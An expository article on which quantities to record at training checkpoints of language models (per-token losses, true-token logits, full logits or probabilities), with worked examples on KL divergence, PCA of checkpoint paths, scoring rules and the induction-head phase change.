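# Per-Token Losses or Full Output Distributions: What to Track Across Training Checkpoints

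## What is recorded at each checkpoint

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many thousands of small steps. The finished model doesn't show how it changed along the way, so researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen moments and run each one on the same set of inputs, the probe set. For each prediction, some record only the loss on the correct answer, which is a single number. Others record the entire probability distribution from which the loss is computed, which for a language model can take tens of thousands of times more space. The choice matters because later analysis cannot detect a change in the model that leaves the recorded numbers the same.

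### From a context to a loss

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, called the context, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are the output distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Four candidates are enough to show the arithmetic, but a working model has far more. The models trained in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) had a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

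The model does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Taking the exponential of each score makes it positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the results add up to one. Logits of 2.18, 1.89, 1.10 and 0.47 would give the four probabilities above. Their exponentials are about 8.85, 6.62, 3.00 and 1.60, which sum to 20.07, so the first probability is 8.85 divided by 20.07, or about 0.44.

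Adding the same constant a to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential and Z by exp(a), which cancels. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) gives the short proof. Logits of 102.18, 101.89, 101.10 and 100.47 therefore give the same prediction as before. This holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The leading token should get a probability of about 0.142, but if rounding turns 128.5 into 128, it gets 0.091.

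Shifts common to all logits do occur in training. The vectors from which a model computes its logits, one per token, tend to move away from the origin together, and this can shift the average logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so two checkpoints can differ in every logit and still make identical predictions.

The loss compares the output distribution with what the text actually contained. Cross-entropy, the usual measure, is −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, where q is the target distribution. Since the text supplies one correct token t, q is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest, and a single term survives:

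loss = −log pₜ = log Z − zₜ.

If the next word is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; base-2 logarithms give bits.

To compare two output distributions with each other, researchers often use KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same tokens it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the result. Suppose a later checkpoint still gives "all" 0.44 and "your" 0.15, but now gives "the" 0.08 and "that" 0.33. The KL divergence from the earlier distribution to the later one is 0.35 nats, while the loss on "all" is 0.82 at both checkpoints.

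### Comparing functions instead of weights

Comparing the weights of two checkpoints is a poor substitute for comparing their outputs, because very different weights can compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this happens. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 400 neurons can be ordered in 400! ways, an 869-digit number. In networks whose neurons pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones, doubling the weights coming into a neuron and halving those going out also leaves the outputs unchanged. The survey also covers the softmax shift, which results from adding one vector to every row of the output layer's weights and so changing all the logits by the same amount.

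The alternative is to treat a model as the function it computes. A function is fully specified by its outputs on all possible inputs, and a probe set approximates this with a finite sample of inputs. Concatenating a checkpoint's outputs on the probe set gives a vector, so each checkpoint becomes a point in function space and a training run becomes a path through it. Two models that compute the same function are represented by the same point, even if their weights differ. However, models that agree on the whole probe set may still disagree on other inputs, so a probe set of English prose would be poorly suited to detecting changes in how a model handles computer code.

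Training paths can look quite different in weight space and function space. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) compares three training runs of one image classifier on 5,000 images, each starting from different random weights. In weight space, the runs started far apart and moved further apart, though all three eventually fit the training images perfectly and reached about 50% accuracy on new ones. In function space, they started at nearly the same point, followed the same path for a time and separated only late in training.

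### What Erhan and colleagues recorded

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) made early and influential use of this idea in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*. At the time, deep networks often trained badly from random weights, but did better if each layer first learned from images without their labels. The researchers wanted to know whether this pre-training led networks to solutions that ordinary training would not reach. They could not tell by comparing weights because, as explained above, permuting the neurons changes the weights but gives the same model.

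Erhan and colleagues ran each partially trained network on the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and joined its outputs into one long vector representing the network's position in function space. The networks ended in a softmax layer that gave a probability for each of the ten digits, so the 10,000 test images produced 100,000 numbers per checkpoint. They did this throughout training for 50 networks with the preliminary stage and 50 without. They then mapped the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours close, and with Isomap, which is designed to preserve the overall layout.

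The two groups began in different regions and stayed there. Within each group, the paths stayed close for about seven passes through the data, then diverged and never came close again. On the Isomap plot, the networks with the preliminary stage occupied a much smaller region, and they grew more alike during training while the others grew less alike. The researchers took the divergence within each group as a sign that each run was settling into a different local minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss, though they admitted that this was hard to guarantee. Test error improved little after the seventh pass, even though the functions were still moving apart.

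In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) later built the same kind of vector from the softmax outputs of image classifiers, again keeping the probability of every class.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of how transformers learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trace the core idea of their method to Erhan's. At each checkpoint, they recorded a language model's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different example sequence. These losses form the checkpoint's per-token loss vector. It holds less information about each prediction than the MNIST vectors did, because each loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, while the MNIST vectors also included the probabilities of the nine wrong digits. They also drew the path with principal component analysis instead of t-SNE and Isomap.

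### How PCA turns the vectors into a path

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) give the standard account in *Principal component analysis*.

1. Stack the checkpoint vectors into a matrix X, with one row per checkpoint and one column per recorded number. Two hundred checkpoints with 10,000 losses each make a 200 × 10,000 matrix.
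2. Centre it. Subtract from every column its average over the checkpoints, so that the origin becomes the average checkpoint and only differences remain.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance. Among all vectors a of length one, choose the one for which the numbers Xa vary most. The solution satisfies Sa = λa, where S is the covariance matrix of the columns; a is an eigenvector of S, and λ is the variance along it. This direction is the first component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The entries of a, the loadings, give the weight of each recorded number in that component.
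4. Compute the scores. Multiplying the centred matrix by a component gives one number per checkpoint. Plotted against the training step, these scores show when the model moved in that direction; plotting the first component's scores against the second's draws the run as a curve.
5. Compute the explained variance, the component's λ divided by the sum of all the λs.

Suppose three checkpoints have losses of (5, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 1) on two tokens. The column averages are 3 and 2, so the centred rows are (2, 1), (0, 0) and (−2, −1). These lie on one line, so the first component points along it and explains 100% of the variance. Its loadings are about 0.89 and 0.45, and the scores are about 2.24, 0 and −2.24. Reversing the signs of both the loadings and the scores would be equally correct, so whether a curve runs left or right has no meaning in itself.

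In real runs, the retained components leave some of the variance unexplained. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, if subjective, threshold for how much these components should cover, but plots usually show only two or three components whatever the percentage. The percentage also describes only the numbers in the matrix, so two components that capture 90% of the variation in losses may capture much less of the variation in the output distributions the losses come from.

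The scores can also be computed from a small table of inner products between the centred rows, 200 × 200 in the example above. The distances between checkpoints completely determine this table, so the recorded numbers affect the shape of the curve only through how far apart they put each pair of checkpoints. This is why the choice of recorded quantity matters so much. In the four-word example, recording the loss on "all" puts the earlier and later checkpoints at distance zero, while recording the four probabilities puts them 0.35 apart in straight-line distance. The KL divergence here is the same to two decimals, but only by coincidence.

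### Four things to record

At each position in the probe set, a researcher can store the per-token loss, the true-token logit (the raw score of the token that actually came next), all the logits, or all the probabilities. The sizes below are for one checkpoint, with 10,000 positions, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and four bytes per number.

| Quantity | At each position | Numbers stored | Size |
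|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss | −log pₜ | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| True-token logit | zₜ | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| All logits | z₁, z₂, … | 500 million | 2 gigabytes |
| All probabilities | p₁, p₂, … | 500 million | 2 gigabytes |

Storage for a whole run is these sizes multiplied by the number of checkpoints. MNIST has ten classes, so storing the full distribution takes only ten times as much space as storing the loss, and the choice mattered little in 2010.

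The full set of logits contains the most information of the four, because the other three can be computed from it. It also includes the shift common to all logits at a position, which has no effect on predictions but can move a checkpoint far in a PCA plot unless the analyst first subtracts the average logit at each position. The probabilities have no such shift, and the loss can be computed directly from them. The loss gives the probability of the correct token and, by subtraction, the total probability of the wrong ones, but not how that total is divided among them.

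The true-token logit, zₜ, takes the same space as the loss and is easy to mistake for it, since each is one number about the correct token. The loss is log Z − zₜ, where Z depends on every token's score, so the logit alone does not determine any probability. It may rise because the correct token's score rose relative to the others, or because all 50,000 scores rose together. Without the other scores, we can't subtract their average to distinguish the two cases.

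Published descriptions do not always make it immediately clear which of these a study used. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines its version of checkpoint PCA, called essential dynamics, for a network's complete output on each input. For the language model, however, the appendix describes a vector of 10,000 logits, one for each of 10,000 chosen tokens. With the model's vocabulary of 5,000, the complete output would have been 50 million numbers.

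Ten thousand losses still contain a lot of information. If a model changes how it ranks the wrong answers in one context, its loss may well change in another context where one of those answers is correct. Experiments could test whether this happens often enough for the losses to stand in for the full distributions. They would compare a path drawn from the losses with one drawn from the distributions, check whether both turn at the same points in training, and, where they disagree, look for what the model has learned that the losses missed.

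## What a single loss keeps and loses

Describing a prediction over V tokens takes V − 1 numbers, because the probabilities must sum to one. The loss fixes only one of them, the probability of the correct token. The prediction can still vary in V − 2 independent directions without changing the loss, and these are the invisible directions at that position. A two-class classifier has none, so its loss determines the whole prediction. The digit classifiers of Erhan and colleagues had eight, and a language model with a 50,304-token vocabulary has 50,302.

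### A large change with no change in loss

In this example, a model has a four-word vocabulary, and the probe text contains "The cat sat". Two checkpoints predict the word after "The cat" as follows.

| Checkpoint | sat | ran | slept | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Later | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The earlier checkpoint gives most of its probability to "the", which is common in English but rarely follows "The cat". By the later checkpoint, the three verbs together have risen from 0.40 to 0.95. The probability of "sat" is 0.20 both times, so the loss stays at −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats. The KL divergence of the earlier distribution from the later one is

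0.10 log(0.10/0.40) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.35) + 0.60 log(0.60/0.05) = −0.139 − 0.125 + 1.491 = 1.227 nats.

The model has learned that a verb follows, and the loss at this position does not show it.

KL divergence splits exactly into a part that the two losses determine and a part that they leave open. Let p and p′ be the two distributions, with t the correct token. Let r and r′ be the same distributions restricted to the wrong tokens and rescaled to add up to one. Then

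KL(p‖p′) = [pₜ log(pₜ/p′ₜ) + (1 − pₜ) log((1 − pₜ)/(1 − p′ₜ))] + (1 − pₜ) KL(r‖r′).

The bracket treats all the wrong tokens as one outcome, and the last term measures how the probability moved among them. In the example, the bracket is zero and the last term is 0.80 × 1.534, which is the full 1.227 nats. Since neither part can be negative, merging outcomes never increases the divergence. Erb and Ay (2020), in *The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis*, call this property information monotonicity. Two losses therefore give a lower bound on how far a prediction has moved. If the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69, the correct token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.50, and the distribution has moved by at least 0.19 nats. The losses give no upper bound, because a wrong token's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero while the loss stays the same.

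Real models vary a great deal in these directions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) evaluated five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They note that a probability of 0.4 on the correct choice of four doesn't determine whether the model answers correctly. It does if the other three choices share the rest equally, but not if one of them has all of it. Among the models they measured, the probability on wrong choices ranged over many orders of magnitude at any given probability of the correct one. This variation made forecasting much harder. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct choice correlated with training compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided that choice's probability by the total for all the available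 choices, the correlation was that high for only 40% of questions.

Training on a position does little to control how probability is divided among the wrong tokens there. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, cross-entropy directly raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the others only because probabilities must add up to one. Training on "The cat sat" alone would have raised the probability of "sat", so the change in the table would come largely from other texts, in which "ran" or "slept" was the correct word.

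A loss can also stay flat because two effects of training on the correct token's probability cancel out. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduces POLCA, a method that attributes changes in each token's loss to separate directions in weight space. Along some directions, loss fell for one of two groups of tokens while it rose for the other. One group contained appositive noun phrases, such as "a doctor" in "my brother, a doctor, called", and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises. The ordinary loss curves for these groups were smooth, and clustering tokens by such curves revealed sudden changes only very early in training. Storing the full output distribution would not separate these effects either, because it contains only their net result.

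A scoring rule grades a predicted distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) cites a 1979 result by Bernardo that, with more than two outcomes, the log loss is essentially the only proper score that depends on the probability of the observed outcome alone. The only variants multiply it by a positive constant or add a number that depends only on the outcome. Every other proper score also depends on the probabilities of other outcomes, so using one to avoid the invisible directions would require those probabilities too.

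The Brier score, for example, is Σᵢ pᵢ² − 2pₜ in the form where lower is better. In the "sat" example it improves from 0.02 to −0.075, so it does reflect the change. But it would also be −0.075 for the distribution (0.20, 0.05, 0.35, 0.40), in which "the" is still the most likely word. The score depends on how evenly the wrong answers share their probability, but not on which answers they are. Any single number leaves most of the distribution undetermined, so the remedy is to record more numbers.

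### A small change with a large effect on the loss

Conversely, the loss can change a lot while the distribution hardly changes, if the text continues with a word that the model gave almost no probability. Suppose the probability of "sat" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, while the other three words go from 0.3333 each to 0.333. The loss falls by 2.30 nats, from 9.21 to 6.91, but the KL divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is only about 0.0014 nats, and about 0.0007 nats in the opposite direction.

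The change in loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old, so any tenfold rise lowers the loss by 2.30 nats, whether the token's final probability is 0.001 or 1. Euclidean distance between loss vectors and PCA both square these changes. Suppose that at another position the correct token rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and there is only one alternative. The loss there falls by 0.59 nats. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.37 nats, more than 250 times the 0.0014 nats in the earlier example, measured in the same direction. Yet the squared change in loss is 0.35, compared with 5.30 for the surprising token in that example, so both methods give the surprising token's position about fifteen times the weight.

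An analysis of changes in per-token loss gives most weight to positions with surprising tokens, where the loss has the most room to fall. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss can fall by only 0.11 nats. Positions that the model predicts well from early in training therefore contribute almost nothing to the analysis, even if the probabilities of the incorrect tokens keep changing.

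In base-2 logarithms, the loss is the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to encode the token using the model's predictions. Raising the token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 saves 3.3 bits, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 0.85. If the surprising token is a name that an earlier sentence makes predictable, the large saving reflects something the model has learned about the text. But the extra weight on small probabilities is misleading if the question is how far the model's predictions have moved.

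Statisticians have long argued over this sensitivity. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) repeats Selten's 1998 criticism that the log score is unbounded and reacts strongly to small changes in the prediction. The paper gives an example with 100 possible labels, where the first is certainly correct. Label smoothing, a technique for discouraging overconfidence, replaces that certainty with a training target of 0.901 for the first label and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that gives the first label a probability of 1 rules out labels that this target allows, so its expected log score is minus infinity, compared with −0.78 for a model that matches the target. Its expected Brier score, in the form where higher is better, is only slightly lower, at 0.802 instead of 0.812.

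Researchers sometimes clip extreme values to limit their effect. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 models by their log-likelihoods on 10,000 short texts, and shows that, under certain conditions, distances between the resulting vectors approximate KL divergence. Before computing the distances, the researchers clipped the lowest 2% of values because extremely low likelihoods would otherwise have had too much influence. When the models are checkpoints of one run, clipping can hide changes between them. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 but stays below the cut-off, it will appear unchanged.

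### What the average guarantees

The loss at one position depends on which token the text happened to contain. Averaging over the tokens that could have come next removes this dependence. Let qᵢ be the probability that token i really follows a given context, and pᵢ the model's probability for it. The expected loss is

−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The first term, H(q), is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even when the true probabilities are known. Changing the model doesn't affect it, so any fall in expected loss is a fall in the second term, the model's KL divergence from the data. That divergence is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. Dawid and colleagues give the general form, in which the expected value of every proper score is an entropy plus a divergence. For the Brier score, the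 divergence is the squared straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose that "sat", "ran", "slept" and "the" follow "The cat" with true probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. The entropy is 1.22 nats. The earlier checkpoint in the first example has an expected loss of 2.01 and the later one 1.26, so the divergence from the data falls from 0.78 to 0.04. Averaging the loss over all four tokens shows a large improvement that does not appear in the loss on "sat" alone.

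The change in loss measured from a single sample depends on which token is drawn. The loss stays the same for "sat", falls by 1.39 nats for "ran" and 1.25 for "slept", and rises by 2.48 for "the". The mean change is −0.74 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.96. One time in twenty, the model would appear to have got much worse. Averaging 100 independent samples from the same context reduces the standard error to about 0.1, small enough to show the improvement clearly.

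Losses that rise during training are common enough that *Rho-1* (2024) gave them their own category. The paper recorded each token's loss after every billion tokens of training and fitted a straight line to the results. It put tokens whose fitted loss fell by more than 0.2 in one category and those whose fitted loss rose by more than 0.2 in another, then split the rest into persistently high and persistently low. A rising loss may mean that the model has unlearned the token, or that the token is like "the" in the example, an unusual continuation that loses probability as the model gets better at predicting the usual ones.

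For natural text, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the entropy has to be estimated. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits curves to the loss as compute increases and uses the constant they level off towards as an estimate of the entropy. On plausible assumptions about unlimited data and compute, the loss above that constant approximates the KL divergence between data and model. The entropy also depends on how much context the model has. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) averages the decomposition over all positions in the context window and notes that more context never increases the entropy. Comparing losses at early and late positions in a text therefore mixes differences in the model's accuracy and in how predictable the text is. The entropy cancels out when one checkpoint's loss is subtracted from another's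 on the same probe set.

The average also hides some differences between checkpoints, because it reflects only how far each one diverges from the data. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. One checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have an expected loss of 0.92 nats and a divergence of 0.22 nats from the data, but their divergence from each other is 0.83 nats. The per-token loss vector distinguishes them, because from the first checkpoint to the second, the loss rises by 1.39 nats wherever the first word occurs and falls by the same amount wherever the second does.

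Keeping the losses separate also preserves their timing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, recording the losses of individual tokens in a fixed validation set. A typical loss stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short interval and then stayed on a lower one. They described each token's loss at training step a with an S-shaped curve,

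loss(a) ≈ ℓ + Δ[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here ℓ is the loss at the final plateau, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and τ is the training step at its centre. Δ can be negative because real losses are noisy and sometimes rise. The loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and these separate drops averaged into a smooth curve.

Across runs with different random seeds, the same token's loss dropped at about the same time and with a similar shape. The token is chosen by chance when the probe set is built, but it then stays the same for every checkpoint, and its loss is a fairly reproducible record of one probability. Treating that loss as representative of the whole prediction can be misleading.

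### Whether a change helped

Unlike a distance between two output distributions, the loss depends on the right answer. If the first example were reversed, so that the model started with the verbs and ended with "the", the straight-line distance between the two distributions would be the same, and the KL divergence would be 0.87 nats instead of 1.23. Neither number would show that the model got worse. The expected loss would show this by rising from 1.26 to 2.01. A path drawn from distributions alone therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a pattern or forgot it. This limitation applies only to the distances, because the losses can still be computed from the stored distributions and the probe text.

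Unlike other scores, the log loss at a position falls only when the probability of the token that occurred rises. With the Brier score, a prediction of (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0) gets 0.125 when the first token is correct, while (0.20, 0.27, 0.27, 0.26) gets a lower, and therefore better, score of −0.15 despite giving that token less probability. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* examines how each rule orders forecasts after the outcome is known. It finds that the quadratic (Brier) rule and the spherical rule, which divides the correct outcome's probability by the length of the probability vector, both do poorly compared with the logarithmic rule.

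The same paper recounts a different objection from Friedman, who argued that a score should also reward a forecast for being close to the truth by some measure of distance. He proved that the quadratic and spherical rules do this and conjectured that the logarithmic rule does not under any such measure. Nau replied that the requirement adds little beyond a consistency condition that is hard to justify.

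A checkpoint can have a lower expected loss than an earlier one even though its probabilities are farther from the true ones in straight-line distance. Suppose the true probabilities of three tokens are 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. One checkpoint gives 0.9000, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and a later one gives 0.910, 0.089 and 0.001. The later checkpoint has the lower expected loss because its probability for the rare token is right, but it is eleven times as far from the truth in straight-line distance. A lower expected loss means a smaller KL divergence from the true distribution, but a PCA plot of the probabilities could show the same step as a move away from the data.

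### Recovering the rest from similar contexts

Suppose the probe set contains many texts with "The cat" or something very similar, and the model makes the same prediction for all of them. Between the two checkpoints of the first example, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92 where the next word is "ran", falls from 2.30 to 1.05 where it is "slept", and rises from 0.51 to 3.00 where it is "the". Each of these losses gives a probability that the loss on "sat" does not. The losses on any three of the four words are enough to reconstruct the whole distribution at both checkpoints, because the four probabilities sum to 1.

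In a large body of text, the same context recurs with different continuations. "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) contrasts this with image classification, where each picture normally has one label. The paper groups the training examples by context and shows that the total loss equals the entropy of the observed frequencies plus the KL divergence of the model from them. So if contexts repeat, the losses on single tokens together compare the model's whole distribution with the observed one.

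Contexts in a probe set usually repeat only approximately. Olsson and colleagues drew every token from a different sequence, so exact repeats of long contexts would have been rare. Recovery then depends on the model treating different contexts alike. A general rule, such as that a verb follows a noun phrase, will affect many positions, and the relevant verb will be the correct answer at some of them. A change confined to one context, such as replacing one wrong surname with another after a particular biography, would not show at any other position.

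Words that never follow a given context are a harder problem, and Thrampoulidis points out that they make up most of the vocabulary. Their losses are never available, and subtracting the known probabilities from one gives only their combined probability. A model could move probability from a harmless misspelling to a serious factual error without changing any recorded loss, if neither appears as the correct next token in a similar context. With 10,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, at least 40,000 tokens are never the correct next token in the probe set.

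### How each representation weights rare and common tokens

Recording the full distribution solves the problem of missing tokens, but a researcher still has to choose a scale for comparing distributions. Suppose a token's probability p changes by a small fraction f, where f = 0.1 is a 10% rise. The table gives the token's approximate contribution to the squared distance between checkpoints and compares tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001 for the same f.

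| Representation | Contribution of one token | Weight of a 0.1 token relative to a 0.0001 token |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | p²f² | 1,000,000 |
| Square roots of probabilities | pf²/4 | 1,000 |
| Centred logits | about f² | 1 |
| Losses | f² for the correct token, 0 for the rest | 1, if both are correct tokens |

Centring the logits means subtracting their average over the vocabulary, and centring the log probabilities in the same way gives the same result. The losses and the centred logits are both on a logarithmic scale, but at each position the loss covers only one token, while the centred logits cover the whole vocabulary.

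The representations give these distances for the first worked example (the shift towards verbs) and the second (the rise of "sat" from 0.0001 to 0.001).

| Measure | Shift towards verbs | Rise of a rare correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss | 0 | 2.30 |
| Distance between probabilities | 0.67 | 0.0010 |
| Distance between square roots | 0.69 | 0.022 |
| Distance between centred logits | 3.11 | 1.99 |
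| KL, earlier from later | 1.23 | 0.0007 |
| KL, later from earlier | 0.87 | 0.0014 |

Measured in probabilities, the rare token's rise is about 0.15% as large as the shift towards verbs. It is 3% as large with square roots of probabilities and 64% with centred logits. The rare token's rise is the larger of the two only when measured in losses.

Square roots come closest to KL divergence. For small changes, KL is approximately Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ²/2, which is twice the sum of the square-root contributions. In the two examples, where the changes are not small, twice the squared distance between square roots is 0.96 and 0.0009, and each lies between that example's two KL values. Erb and Ay call the square-root distance the Hellinger distance and relate it to the Fisher metric, a way of measuring lengths in the space of distributions. The Fisher distance is 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢp′ᵢ)), which is at most π.

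The Fisher metric is also the only metric that stays the same under equivalent ways of dividing the outcomes. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens for the same word, and the model always splits the word's probability between them in the same ratio. Merging the two tokens leaves the Hellinger distance between checkpoints unchanged, but changes the straight-line distance between probabilities and the distance between logits. Since the division of text into tokens is partly arbitrary, this is a practical reason to take square roots of the probabilities before running PCA.

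Logits have the opposite strength, sensitivity to very small probabilities. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) identify the distance between centred logits with the Aitchison distance, which statisticians use for data made up of proportions. They prove that the squared logit distance, averaged over inputs, is always at least twice the KL divergence. An upper bound requires every probability to exceed some minimum m, and the squared distance is then at most 4(log m)²/m times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, m can be no greater than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a tiny KL divergence therefore barely limits how much the logits can differ in practice.

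They also trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", some by matching its probabilities through minimising KL divergence and others by matching its logits. On a set of images with labelled attributes, the students trained on logits better preserved the attributes that a simple linear classifier could read from the teacher's last layer. Near-zero probabilities thus carry information about a network's internal representations that hardly affects its predictions, so a researcher studying those representations has good reason to keep the logits.

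When tracking predictions, the same sensitivity can hide the changes of interest. Suppose 40,000 rare tokens share 1% of the probability, and half of them rise by about 10% while the other half fall by the same proportion. They add about 400 to the squared logit distance, roughly forty times as much as the whole shift towards verbs. The KL divergence from these changes is about 0.00005 nats.

The logit scale has no upper limit either. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) contrasts the Aitchison geometry, where a distribution moves off to infinity as its probability concentrates on one outcome, with the Fisher geometry, which is finite. Thrampoulidis shows how training can produce such movement. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so if a word never follows a certain context in the training data, the model can always reduce its loss slightly by lowering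 that word's logit further. He analyses linear models trained by gradient descent on data that allow the loss to approach its minimum. The differences between logits settle down for words that do occur, but the weights keep growing in directions that push the probabilities of the other words towards zero. The logits therefore keep moving for as long as training continues, even though the probabilities and losses converge.

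## Per-token losses and the induction-head phase change

Olsson and colleagues used per-token losses to study an abrupt change early in the training of language models. They suspected that the change came from the appearance of components they called induction heads. Their study shows how much researchers can learn about such a change from losses alone.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

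A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text in layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head finds the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

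An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each position. If B follows A, the position of B then records that A came just before. When A appears again, the induction head attends to positions with that record and so finds B. An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because its heads attend based only on the token at each position, without information about what preceded it.

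To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens, which knowledge of English does not help predict. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Neither test uses the loss. The copying test compares the head's effects on the logits of many tokens, after subtracting the average.

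"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The paper uses "in-context learning" to mean that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Its in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A score of −0.4 means that the later loss is 0.4 nats lower, so the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high. The paper usually describes this as 0.4 nats of in-context learning.

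### The turn in the training path

The study covered 34 transformers. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with only attention layers and half with the usual MLP layers as well. Six were larger, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were variants with different training text or a modified architecture, along with their controls.

The researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, evenly spaced over about 10 billion training tokens. For each large model they had 14 or 15 checkpoints, each with twice as many training steps as the one before. They ran every checkpoint on 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens. They averaged the losses at each position to compute the in-context learning score, and used the loss at one randomly chosen position in each excerpt to build the per-token loss vector.

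They then ran PCA on the vectors of all twelve small models together, a matrix of 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns, and did the same for the six large models. The paths of the models in each group therefore share the same axes, and the components reflect differences between models as well as changes during training.

Several things happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, an interval the researchers call the phase change:

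- In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant.
- Induction heads formed.
- The average loss curve showed a small bump, the only place where its descent did not steadily slow.
- The paths in the PCA plots turned sharply.

The ordinary one-layer models were the exception. They formed no induction heads, never gained much in-context learning, and followed a path without the turn.

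The researchers chose the interval from the rate of change of the in-context learning score, so the method did not guarantee that the PCA paths would turn there. The timing is less precise than it looks in the plots. Elsewhere, the paper puts the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Most of the large models have only one checkpoint inside the interval, at about 4.3 billion tokens, because their checkpoints were saved on a doubling schedule. In a later study of a small language model, with more checkpoints, the sharp turn appeared as a smooth curve.

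Each model was also trained only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change. An experiment with the architecture makes it unlikely that this schedule alone caused the change. In the modified models, each head could combine what it reads at one position with what it reads at the position before, so a single layer could perform induction. One-layer models with this modification acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than unmodified controls.

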